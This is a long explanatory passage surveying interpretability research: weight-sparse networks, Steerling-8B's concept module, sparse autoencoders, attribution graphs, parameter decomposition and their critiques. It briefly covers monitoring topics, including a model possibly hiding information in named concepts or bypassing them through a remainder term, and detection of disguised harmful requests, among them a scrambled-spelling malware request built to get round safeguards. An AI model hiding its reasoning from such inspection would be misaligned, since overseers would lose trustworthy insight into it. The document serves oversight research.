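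More encouragingly, when the researchers widened a network but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, it became better at predicting code and its circuits became smaller. So readability and ability can improve together, but this requires a much larger matrix made up mostly of zeros. Beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, the researchers struggled to keep the networks readable. They hope to build a readable model as capable as GPT-3 for research, and GPT-3 has 175 billion weights.

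With this much overhead, weight-sparse networks fall far short of the speed condition. They could still be useful if people could read a sparse network while computers ran a dense one.

### Bridges to an existing model

Gao and colleagues tried this by training a sparse network alongside an existing dense one. They connected the two with a bridge before each attention part and each MLP part. Each bridge has an encoder, which translates the dense network's activations into the sparse network's, and a decoder, which translates them back.

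Besides rewarding accurate translation, the training runs hybrids of the two networks and rewards them for making the same predictions as the original dense network. In one kind of hybrid, the dense network processes the text up to some point, a bridge translates its activations, and the sparse network does the rest. In the other kind, the sparse network goes first. If both kinds match the dense network's predictions, the two networks have probably reached corresponding stages of the computation at the point where the hybrid switches.

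The researchers tested the bridges by changing channels in the sparse network and passing the changes to the dense one. In a sparse network connected to a four-layer dense network, they found a channel that indicated whether a quotation mark was single or double. They gave the dense network code with a double opening mark, calculated how the sparse channel would change if the mark were single, and passed this change through the bridge. The dense network's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. In another test, they changed a channel that helps predict whether a line of code ends in a colon. The dense network's prediction moved in the expected direction, but less strongly.

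These edits show that a part people can recognise in the sparse network can point to a related pattern in the dense one, but not that the sparse network fully accounts for the dense one. Each hybrid in training switches networks only once, and the researchers describe the results as preliminary. For large models, they suggest saving compute by training a bridged sparse network only on a narrow kind of text that matters for safety, such as text involving deception. This would not explain the whole model, and developers would have to know which situations to include.

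Bridges would be easier to trust if sparse and dense networks tended to learn the same circuits anyway. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found that the measured similarity depends heavily on the method of comparison. They trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to predict steps in short logical proofs, and compared the circuits of a dense network with those of one in which 75 percent of the weights were zero. The ten highest-scoring attention heads in each network overlapped heavily, but many heads had equal scores, and the overlap fell sharply when the researchers broke ties at random. The overlap between groups of connections was low and sometimes close to chance. Their sparse network was also much less sparse than those at OpenAI, so the results leave open whether a very sparse network would resemble a dense one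 more or less closely.

### Whether the circuits are faithful

A small circuit can do a task well without being the one the complete network uses. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this problem; they check a circuit by freezing the nodes outside it at their average activations. A stricter test, causal scrubbing, requires the circuit to keep working when the activation of each supposedly irrelevant node is replaced with one the node had on some other text. It also requires that activations with the same supposed meaning be interchangeable. The circuits do not fully pass, and the first requirement alone was much harder to meet than the researchers' own check.

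A researcher who later replicated the work, training sparse networks on simple English stories, largely confirmed that their circuits are smaller but also found more specific problems. On two of three tasks, the sparse networks had smaller circuits than a dense one. On the third, only two of the sparse networks did, and by a smaller margin. The researcher then checked whether the pruned circuits matched what the complete networks do.

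One check used a nonsense version of a pronoun task. In the ordinary version, the network must produce "he" or "she" after a sentence about someone with a male or female name. In the nonsense version, the correct answer was "is" for men and "when" for women, a rule the network had no reason to learn. Pruning still produced a circuit with more than 95 percent accuracy, using about 30 nodes compared with about 10 for the ordinary task. The larger size is some reassurance, but pruning had evidently assembled a mechanism that the network had not learned in training.

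Another check tested whether pruned circuits matched the full network on new kinds of input. In sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him", because it refers to the first person. The pruning data contained only pairs of opposite gender, so choosing the pronoun that fits the first name gave the same answers as choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. One of the full networks was right 81 percent of the time even when both names had the same gender, so it was not simply choosing the opposite. The researcher pruned this network 100 times with different random settings, and 77 runs reached the target error. Many of the resulting circuits almost always failed on same-gender pairs, so anyone who relied on them would have predicted the opposite of what the network usually does on those pairs.

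Pruning could also change the roles of individual nodes. In one complete network, an attention head attended back to the person's name, as expected. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended to all tokens equally and still worked, because the remaining nodes carried information only at names. In another circuit, a node that responded to male names in the complete network responded to female names after pruning.

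A plausible explanation for these failures is that when the pruning program switches off many nodes at once, it can select a combination whose effects happen to cancel out in a useful way. The network's normalisation step, which rescales activations, can then amplify the weak signal that remains. When the researcher fixed the rescaling at the values from the complete network, the program needed much larger circuits to reach the same error.

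Part of the problem may be that the researcher set inactive nodes to zero in most of these tests, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to average values. The researcher chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. With averages, a circuit needed about 100 nodes just to match a pronoun to a name. Others who had seen similar effects suggested switching off random or deliberately unfavourable selections of the nodes outside a circuit, so that no circuit could depend on one lucky combination of them.

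The criticism applies to the pruning and does not settle whether sparse training itself makes networks easier to understand. It does not refute the bracket circuit, because the predicted failure on long lists occurred in the complete network. But the figure of 16 depends on pruning in both the sparse and the dense network, so the advantage could be smaller or larger with a more faithful method. Sheng and Fu offer some evidence that pruned circuits can identify parts with a real role. They compared proofs that need one logical rule with proofs that combine two or more, and found that some components appeared only in the circuits for the combined proofs. Switching these off in a sparse network made it worse at combined proofs but left it mostly able to do the simpler ones.

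### Describing one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time instead of pruning the network. They tested whether a short description could capture when the weight matters, across all the text a network normally processes. This method does not require choosing a task first, and because all other weights stay in place, the result cannot come from a lucky combination of removals.

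For each weight, the method finds the places in the text where removing that weight changes the predictions most. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then reads these places and proposes 100 conditions as short Python functions. For one weight, the best condition was that the current token is "import" or "from".

To test a condition, the researchers keep the weight only where the condition holds. This should undo at least 75 percent of the damage that removing the weight everywhere causes. They then keep the weight only where the condition does not hold, which should undo at most 25 percent. They exclude conditions that hold at more than half of all positions, because "always" would otherwise pass for every weight. For the strictest measure, they retest the best condition on ten new samples of text.

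| Network | Kind | Nonzero weights with a description that held up |
|---|---|---|
| Python network from Gao and colleagues | sparse | 15.0% |
| Story network from the replication | sparse | 9.6% |
| Story network from the replication | dense | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a small public language model | dense | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a higher range for sparse networks, 12 to 31 percent. By either figure, sparse training made far more weights describable. The comparison between the two story networks is the most informative because they have the same design and learned from the same text. In the sparse networks, about a quarter of the weights with large effects had a description that held up.

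The descriptions can also add detail about what a neuron seems to do. For example, one neuron in the Python network responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Some of the conditions for these weights cover one-digit numbers, and others cover two- or three-digit numbers.

About 85 percent of the nonzero weights in the better sparse network have no description that passed the test. Some may have a clear role that the test cannot express. Its conditions mostly concern one token and its immediate neighbours, so none covered a situation like "inside an open quotation", which the network needs to track to close a string. A description also specifies only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation. Someone would still have to work out how thousands of these contributions combine.

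### Naming the concepts in advance

Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, chose a rule that needs far less computation. Their model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. It is a diffusion language model that produces text in blocks of 64 tokens, starting each block as blanks and filling them in step by step. Most of it is an ordinary transformer, but the researchers added a concept module between the last layer and the unembedding, the step that scores the possible next tokens.

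The module needs a list of concepts, which the researchers built with a system called Atlas. Atlas collected hundreds of millions of descriptive tags from millions of documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, including topics and features such as tone. A separate model marked which concepts occur in each passage of the training data. To check the names, the researchers showed people the words most characteristic of a concept and asked how well different names fitted. The average scores out of 5 were 3.98 for names from Atlas, 3.50 for names written by other people, and 2.72 for names of similar but wrong concepts.

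At each token, the module splits the final state of the residual stream, h, into a sum of three lists of numbers:

h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, comes from the named concepts. Each has its own list of numbers, and the module gives each concept an activation between 0 and 1. It multiplies each list by its concept's activation and adds the results. The second part, u, works the same way with about three times as many unnamed concepts, which the model learns for itself. The last part, ε, is what remains of h after subtracting k and u.

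The unembedding is linear, so applying it to the sum gives the same scores as applying it to each of the three parts and adding the results. The researchers can therefore calculate exactly how much each concept contributed to the score of any possible next token. In the final version, only the 32 strongest named concepts and the 128 strongest unnamed ones can contribute at each token, so an explanation has at most 160 concepts and a remainder.

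Training has to connect each named concept to its name. The labels show that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage but not at which token, so the training program calculates the probability that it occurs at least once. If a concept's activations at three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, this probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. The program then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between this probability and the label. Early in training, it also often replaces the model's activations with the correct labels. Otherwise the module would receive unreliable guesses, and the model could more easily learn to hide other information in a named concept.

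The list of named concepts stays the same in every model trained with it. Sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of features from a finished network, can produce different dictionaries from different random starts. The ParityTransformer, a design from July 2026, also avoids this variation, by replacing the learned dictionary with a fixed hash, a rule that training does not change.

In principle, people can also use a named concept to control what the model writes. To make Steerling write more about a subject, the researchers add that concept's list of numbers to the residual stream. After the main training, this worked poorly for many of the rarer concepts and made the text less fluent. The model had never encountered such changes during training, so the researchers added a short stage that taught it to respond to them. The edits then brought out the concept more strongly than prompting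 had with the earlier version of the model, but the text was worse. An AI judge gave the edited results 1.25 out of 2 for how clearly the concept appeared and 1.06 for quality, compared with 0.91 and 1.59 for prompting.

### How large the tax is

Madsen and colleagues conclude that the interpretability tax is small and does not grow with scale. To measure it, they trained many networks with and without the concept module, varying the amount of computation by a factor of up to about 1,000. They tested both diffusion models and ordinary language models, which predict one token after another, and fitted scaling laws to the results. These are formulas that predict a network's error from its size, training data and computation.

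Each tenfold increase in computation reduced the diffusion models' error by about 11 percent without the module and about 15 percent with it. For the ordinary language models, the figures were about 13 and 15 percent. Taken at face value, this would mean that models with the module eventually overtake models without it.

The researchers attribute the improvement to the module's shrinking share of the network. The list of concepts has the same length in every network, so the module takes up about 89 percent of all parameters at the smallest scale but only about 4 percent in Steerling. This puts the smallest networks with a module at a large disadvantage that fades as the networks grow, which makes the improvement look steeper than it would among large networks only. The fitted curves support the claim that the tax does not keep growing over the range tested, but they are weaker evidence of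 its exact size in a much larger model. When the researchers used the small networks to predict Steerling's error, they got 2.61 nats, and the actual figure was 2.72.

Benchmarks give a rougher estimate of how much the module reduces performance. Steerling averaged 51.6 percent on seven common tests, compared with 48.2 percent for Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, and 60.0 percent for the later Llama 3 8B. The six models in the comparison averaged about 58 percent, but their developers used 2 to 16 times as much computation, along with different data and designs, so the comparison cannot isolate the module's effect. After further training to follow instructions, Steerling fell further behind the stronger models, averaging 33.6 percent on six tests compared with 55.4 percent for Llama 3 8B. It is still capable for the amount of computation used to train it, and its overhead is tiny compared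 with that of weight sparsity, which requires a hundred times as much computation.

### How much bypasses the named concepts

The remainder, ε, helps explain the low tax. The three parts always add up to the original h, so during prediction the unembedding can receive everything it would have received without the module. The module labels some of this information but does not have to block the rest. Training randomly drops parts of the remainder to discourage the model from relying on it.

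When the researchers removed the remainder from a test model with about 1.5 billion parameters, its abilities dropped sharply. On HellaSwag, a test with four possible answers to each question, it scored about 31 percent, compared with 36 percent with the remainder and 25 percent for guessing. The researchers kept the remainder because they did not know how the loss would change at larger scale. The interpretability tax is therefore small when a model can bypass the concepts through the remainder, but considerably larger, at least at this scale, when it cannot.

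To measure how much goes through the module, Madsen and colleagues calculate its concept contribution. They take the absolute sizes of the three contributions to a token's score and work out what share comes from k and u together. In Steerling this share was 87.6 percent, and it rose to 89.3 percent after the model learned to follow instructions. But the measure counts unnamed concepts as well as named ones. Suppose the contributions to two scores are as follows:

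| | Named concepts | Unnamed concepts | Remainder | Concept contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First score | 7 | 1 | 2 | 80% |
| Second score | 1 | 7 | 2 | 80% |

Both scores use the same measure, but concepts with readable names account for most of the first and less than half of the second. The 87.6 percent figure therefore does not measure how much Steerling's predictions depend on the 33,000 named concepts. People can try to name the unnamed concepts afterwards, but they face the same difficulty as with an ordinary network.

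Even a small remainder can decide a prediction, because predictions depend on the difference between scores. If the concepts give both "yes" and "no" 9 points and the remainder adds 1 point to "yes", then "yes" scores higher only because of the remainder, even though the concepts contribute 90 percent of its score.

A named concept can also contain information that its name doesn't suggest. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also contains information about gender. Its effect on a prediction would be calculated exactly, but a person who read the label would misunderstand the reason for the prediction. Training discourages overlap between the named and unnamed parts, but the measure it uses detects only linear relationships. That measure also rose from 1.55 to 2.86 when the model learned to follow instructions, so the two parts overlapped more.

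The module's position after the last layer also limits what it can explain, because all the earlier layers are still ordinary dense matrices. If Steerling identifies a text as medical, the module can show that the concept "medicine" affected the next word, but not how the earlier layers detected that concept. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that people can understand the entire model. A weight-sparse network exposes the steps that Steerling's module leaves out, but its inventors consider it too expensive for frontier models.

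## The case for translating trained networks into labelled parts

Weight-sparse networks and Steerling both require a developer to train a new model. Researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the interpretability company Goodfire have also tried building a readable account of a trained model without changing it. The account lists the concepts the model uses and shows how they lead to its predictions. The model keeps all its abilities, and researchers can study one that people already use. But the account may be incomplete or wrong.

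### Why neurons seemed to be the wrong unit

This approach grew out of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents concepts as overlapping directions. Suppose a network has only two numbers in which to store three concepts: rain, opera and cheese. It can give each concept its own direction, with the three spread evenly around a circle:

| Concept | Direction |
|---|---|
| rain | (1, 0) |
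| opera | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| cheese | (−0.5, −0.87) |

If rain is present with strength 2, the two numbers are (2, 0). To measure a concept, a later layer multiplies these numbers by the concept's direction, entry by entry, and adds the results. This gives 2 for rain and −1 for each of the other concepts. If the layer then sets negative numbers to zero, only rain is left, which is correct.

If rain and opera are both present with strength 2, the numbers become (1, 1.73), and the later layer measures 1 for each, half the true strength. If all three concepts are equally strong, their directions cancel to (0, 0) and the network loses all three. The scheme works only when few concepts are present at once. That condition is plausible for language, since most concepts are absent from most sentences.

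The first number rises with rain and falls with opera and cheese. By itself it would look polysemantic, although each concept has a definite direction. If real networks work this way, researchers should look for directions rather than meaningful neurons. This hypothesis shaped most of the field's methods for several years, but other researchers now have evidence that neurons are more readable than it suggests, and mathematics limits how many concepts can share a layer.

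### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns such directions from another network's recorded activations. As Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe it, the autoencoder approximates each activation x, a list of numbers, as a weighted sum:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The directions d₁ to dₘ stay the same for every input. The strengths z₁ to zₘ change with each token, are never negative, and are mostly zero. To calculate them, the autoencoder multiplies x by a matrix, adds a constant to each result, and sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts the directions and the matrix to reduce the average of

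‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

where x̂ is the weighted sum. The first term is the squared error of the approximation, and the second is a penalty on the total strength. A larger λ gives shorter descriptions but less accurate ones.

The penalty should make the directions meaningful. Opera with strength 2 produces the numbers (−1, 1.73). An autoencoder with only the directions left, right, up and down would need 1 unit of left and 1.73 units of up, a total of 2.73. With a direction for opera, it would need only 2 units. If opera comes up often enough, training should therefore find its direction.

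Real autoencoders are much larger. For Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 directions, 32 times as many as there are numbers in the residual stream. After training, a person or another language model reads the passages where a feature is most active and writes a label for it. Researchers found features for DNA sequences and legal terms in small transformers, and later trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

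### Transcoders and replacement models

A sparse autoencoder lists the concepts present at one point in a network but does not show how the network computed them. A transcoder fills this gap by learning to produce the same output as an MLP from the same input, using a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, presented Anthropic's cross-layer version. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. For layer ℓ, the calculation is:

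a(ℓ) = J(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ. The matrix E(ℓ) detects features in it, and J sets every value below a threshold to zero, which gives the feature activations a(ℓ). The D matrices turn the features of layer ℓ and all earlier layers into ŷ(ℓ), an estimate of the MLP's output. As with a sparse autoencoder, training reduces the squared error plus a penalty on active features.

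Replacing the MLPs with these estimates produces a replacement model, which keeps the original attention layers. The team built one with 10 million features for an 18-layer transformer and one with 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. The replacement model for the 18-layer transformer agreed with the original on the most likely next token for 50 percent of test prompts. The researchers used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, so easy cases did not inflate the figure. Errors also build up, because each layer of the replacement model works with the slightly wrong results of the layers before it.

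To study a particular prompt, the researchers run the original model, record how far each estimate is from the true MLP output, and add the difference back as an error term. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each head takes from each token, and its normalisation values. The corrected version, called the local replacement model, produces exactly the same output as the original. It would do so however poor the features were, so the match is not evidence that the features are right.

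With the attention patterns and normalisation fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions. A feature with activation 3, connected to a later feature with weight 0.5, contributes 1.5 to it. An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions, from the words of the prompt to the predicted token. The graph for a short prompt can have millions of connections, so a program keeps only the most influential parts. This typically removes nine out of ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 percent. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain, and people then group features with related meanings by hand.

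### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first identify the state as Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used an attribution graph to find out which it does.

In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that promote the name of a capital. Together these activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both the two-step route and a shortcut.

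Because the graph describes the local replacement model, the researchers then checked it by changing groups of features in the original:

| Change | What the model predicts |
|---|---|
| none | Austin |
| suppress the "Dallas" features | other state capitals |
| suppress the "say a capital" features | words that are not capitals |
| suppress "Texas" and add "California" | Sacramento |

The researchers had found the California features by repeating the analysis with Oakland in place of Dallas. The last change is the most informative, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not produce Sacramento. The prompt still mentions Dallas, and the answer changes only because the researchers replaced the middle step. Similar swaps worked for places other than American states, though some needed a stronger intervention.

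An arithmetic test gave less clear results. To calculate 36 + 59, Haiku uses one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum, then combines them to get 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. It seems to have kept the tens digit and added 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. So the graph correctly identified which features affect the last digit, but didn't predict exactly what changing them would do.

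Such experiments are also fairly coarse. The researchers usually changed many features at once and tried several layers, then used the layer with the largest effect. It was easier to confirm that a group of features pushes the output in the expected direction than to confirm any single connection.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even for those prompts, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

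Error terms influence later features but have no inputs of their own, so nobody can trace a path back through them. For example, Haiku refused a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitalization. Nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so Ameisen and colleagues could not find what had activated the refusal features. The transcoder had been trained on more ordinary text and represented this input poorly. Developers would most want an explanation for unusual inputs like this, which are designed to get around a model's safeguards.

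The graphs also take the attention patterns as given. When the team asked Haiku what year the Second World War ended and offered three options, the graph showed that the model chose (B) because features marked that option as correct. It did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year, because that happened in the attention layers. A graph of active features can also miss features that matter because they have been suppressed. For example, features for familiar names turn off Haiku's features for being unable to answer.

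Ameisen and colleagues tested whether the transcoder works as the original does by making the same changes to the local replacement model and the original, then comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean exactly the same direction). Over more layers, the effects differed much more.

Features can be too narrow. The researchers wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" but found no feature that was active on all of them, because the transcoder had split the concept into several features for different contexts. Larger transcoders split concepts more finely, so adding features to reduce the error terms can make the account harder to read.

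### Splitting the weights instead

A transcoder is a different kind of function from the MLPs it imitates, so it can produce the same outputs by a different method. Parameter decomposition avoids this problem by splitting the network's own weights into parts that add up to the original weights.

The bakery's first matrix shows the idea. It turns orders into ingredients, and it is the sum of one part for cakes and one for loaves:

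| | Complete matrix | Cake part | Loaf part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flour | 2, 5 | 2, 0 | 0, 5 |
| Sugar | 3, 1 | 3, 0 | 0, 1 |

Deleting the loaf part doesn't change the result for an order of only cakes. The scrambled matrix splits the same way, into one part for cakes, with the column (−5, 4), and one for loaves, with the column (7, −3).

With a trained network, nobody knows the products in advance, and there are infinitely many ways to split a matrix. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) therefore sets three requirements. The parts must add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be necessary for any given input, and each should be simple. An earlier method from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, largely recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks, but it needed a lot of tuning and sometimes mixed mechanisms together.

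Goodfire extended the approach to a complete language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), which splits each matrix into parts of the simplest kind, of the form uvᵀ. Each part measures how strongly the input points in direction v and writes that amount in direction u. For instance, the cake part takes the number of cakes as input and writes 2 units of flour and 3 of sugar for each. A matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

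A second network estimates how necessary each part is for each token, from 0 to 1. If a part scores 0, people should be able to remove some or all of it without affecting the output. This must hold for every combination of unnecessary parts, not only when all of them are removed. Suppose one part adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing either one alone changes it, so the method should count both as necessary. A similar cancellation may have produced the misleading pruned circuits in weight-sparse networks. To catch such cancellations, the training program removes random combinations of parts and searches for the combination whose removal changes the output most.

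The model had four layers and 67 million weights, about 2,600 times fewer than GPT-3. The researchers left out the embedding and decomposed the remaining 24 matrices, which hold about 28 million weights. The decomposition used roughly 10,000 parts, and an average of 205 were necessary at each token. Unlike a transcoder, the method did not split concepts further when it had four times as many parts available, and it used about the same number as before.

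The method also worked on attention layers. In one layer, Bushnaq and colleagues found a pair of parts that makes several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing one of the pair greatly reduced this attention. Researchers who studied each head separately would have missed this shared mechanism.

The researchers measured how much of the model the parts capture by comparing its predictions with those it made earlier in training. The model predicted text about as well using only the parts marked as necessary as it had after 8 to 12 percent of training. In an earlier study, putting a sparse autoencoder into a single layer of GPT-4 reduced that model to its level after 10 percent of training. The Goodfire result covers every layer, but the model is far smaller.

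### Six parts or 150

One of their examples shows that a short explanation can mislead. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 59 percent. The researchers first looked for the smallest set of parts that could make this prediction, without testing harmful combinations of removals. They found six parts in two paths. In one path, the word "lost" receives the information that the princess is female. The other path detects the verb and makes a pronoun more likely.

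With only these six parts, the probability of "her" was 90 percent, higher than in the complete model. But it fell below 0.05 percent when the researchers left in the worst combination they could find of the supposedly unnecessary parts. The six parts can produce the right word, but they don't include everything that makes other words less likely. A search that tested harmful combinations kept 150 parts, and with these the probability of "her" was 44 percent in the worst case. The researchers did not try to understand all 150.

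The decomposition as a whole has the same weakness. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination of supposedly unnecessary parts, the predictions differed moderately from the original network's, by 0.83 on a scale where 0 means identical. After 320 steps the difference was 40, so some of those parts matter a great deal in combination. Bushnaq and colleagues want the method to be more robust, but they argue that perfect robustness could rule out sensible explanations, because a search can exploit random interference that never matters in practice.

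They also used the decomposition to edit the model. One part was active at the start of emoticons such as ":)". The researchers changed this part's output direction so that the model completed them as surprised faces. A standard fine-tuning method achieved the same change with fewer side effects when trained on 947 examples. With only 10 examples, fine-tuning disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more. The researchers had picked an unusually easy case, but they based the edit on knowing what the part does. In their announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale".

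### Readable features in random networks

If labelled features describe what a network has learned, a network that has learned nothing should not have them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the weights with random numbers and trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting networks' activations. A language model then labelled the features and used the labels to identify where each feature was active. In many cases, especially with the larger models, the labels worked about as well as those for the trained networks.

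A possible explanation is that text already has a sparse structure, because most words are absent from most passages, and even a random network passes this structure on. A label can then describe the text accurately without showing anything about what the network learned. But Heap and colleagues also found a difference that the scores did not reflect. In trained networks, features in later layers respond to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random networks they still respond to only one token or a few.

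Korznikov and colleagues looked for the same problem in artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They stored 3,200 features, some common and some rare, in lists of 100 numbers, with about 20 features active at a time. Three of four types of sparse autoencoder accounted for 71 percent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, almost all of them common. The best type recovered 43 percent. An autoencoder can therefore approximate the data well without finding the true features, and it would be likely to miss a rare but dangerous tendency.

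On real models, they compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions whose directions or activation patterns they had partly or wholly fixed at random. These versions did about as well as the ordinary ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on how well labels fit and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing a model's behaviour. In the mildest version, however, training could turn each direction by up to 37 degrees from its random start, which leaves considerable room for learning.

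This criticism only partly applies to the Dallas experiment, which tested what the features do in the original model as well as whether their labels sound right. But partly random features can also pass a general editing test, so a successful edit is stronger evidence when it confirms a specific prediction, as the change to Sacramento did.

### Practical tests at Google DeepMind

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders help with the practical task of detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised with tricks that the detector had not seen in training. They compared the autoencoder's features with a linear probe, which computes a score as a weighted sum of the raw activations, using weights learned from labelled examples.

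The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new tricks. A detector based on a single feature could not fit the training examples. One based on about 20 features fit them but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new tricks. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe also did worse when given the autoencoder's approximation instead of the real activations, which suggests that the approximation had lost some information about harmful intent.

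*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders on several tasks. After these and other disappointing results, the DeepMind team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

Supporters can answer that a linear probe finds only what someone already knows to look for and has labelled examples of, while an autoencoder can reveal things nobody was looking for. Smith and colleagues used one to discover that their harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended with a bracket, so a detector could have learned the formatting instead of harmful intent. This is an advantage for exploring a model, although Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods can reveal such flaws too. It does not help anyone who wants to replace the activations with the features,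 because the features would still lack the lost information about harmful intent.

### Concepts that lie on curves

A sparse autoencoder describes everything in terms of straight directions, but networks represent some concepts as curves. According to Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, published in May 2026, language models arrange the months of the year in a loop and historical years along a smooth curve. January and July are on opposite sides of the loop, so moving a model's activation in a straight line from one to the other would take it through the middle, which doesn't represent any month. Moving it around the loop would take it through the months in between.

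The company showed the consequences in a small model trained to predict images of a car in a valley. The model represented the car's possible positions as points along a curve in its activation space. When researchers moved the activation along that curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly over the hills. Moving the activation in a straight line instead garbled the image or made the car jump to another place.

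A sparse autoencoder tends to break such a curve into many features. In one language model, Goodfire found a curve that arranges words by how closely they rhyme with "door". The autoencoder split it into more than 20 features, with labels such as words beginning with "Hor" or "Port" and the token "Horde". Many of these labels are reasonable, but nobody would guess from the list that the curve had to do with rhyme.

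This is a problem with the choice of parts more than with the approach. Goodfire still considers sparse autoencoders valuable and says that researchers can reconstruct curves from the autoencoders' features. Parameter decomposition does not assume that concepts are straight directions, since it splits up the weights that act on the representation. But someone would then have to work out which parts belong to the same curve, which a long list of separately labelled parts does not show.

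### Explaining the model or replacing it

None of these accounts can yet replace the original model. The uncorrected replacement model comes closest to running by itself, but it uses the original's attention layers and gave a different answer from the original on half of the test prompts. The local version always gives the same answer as the original, but someone must first run the original on each prompt to get the error terms and attention patterns. An attribution graph cannot produce an answer, because it records how strongly one part influenced another on a single prompt, but not the function that connects them. Bushnaq and colleagues make the same point about their own graphs.

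With parameter decomposition, the parts and the small remainder add up to the complete model, with all its abilities. But running all of them is the same as running the original, and their effects still combine at the nonlinear steps in ways that the labels don't describe. Running only the necessary parts raises the average prediction error from 2.71 nats to about 3. It also requires running the original, because the second network needs the original's activations to choose those parts.

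The accounts are more useful as explanations, because a partial explanation can still lead to a correct prediction, as it did for Sacramento. A developer who uses one this way keeps the original model running at full speed, including any mechanism the explanation has missed.

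## The case that ordinary neurons are already readable

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders and transcoders because a network's own neurons seemed too jumbled to read. In October 2023, researchers at Anthropic wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". One of their examples was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

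Three years later, Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. He thinks that most neurons have one main job, so people can study the original network directly, without replacing its matrices or training a second model to explain them. If this is right, a readable form already exists and has no interpretability tax, because the model doesn't change. There would also be no error terms like those that kept Anthropic's researchers from explaining why Haiku refused the scrambled malware request.

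Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during the company's talks with Goodfire.

### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

If a neuron responds to several things because of superposition, the combination is largely arbitrary, so knowing one of them tells you almost nothing about the others.

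Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity to what the essay calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect something closely related, and then something related to that. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", which contains them, and then "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but does not contain "iy". Each step is reasonable, but someone who saw only the first and last would think the neuron responds to two unrelated things.

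If most neurons grow this way, researchers can look for the connection between the things a neuron responds to, and often find a short description that covers them all. But those things are still different, so someone who sees only that the neuron is active cannot tell whether the text contains a string of letters or a phrase about home repairs.

### The car among the dogs

Cammarata helped establish the view that the essay rejects. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah examined InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, and found a car detector that seemed to feed into neurons for dogs. They concluded that the network was storing the car in a combination of dog neurons, and that later neurons could recover it. This became the standard example of superposition.

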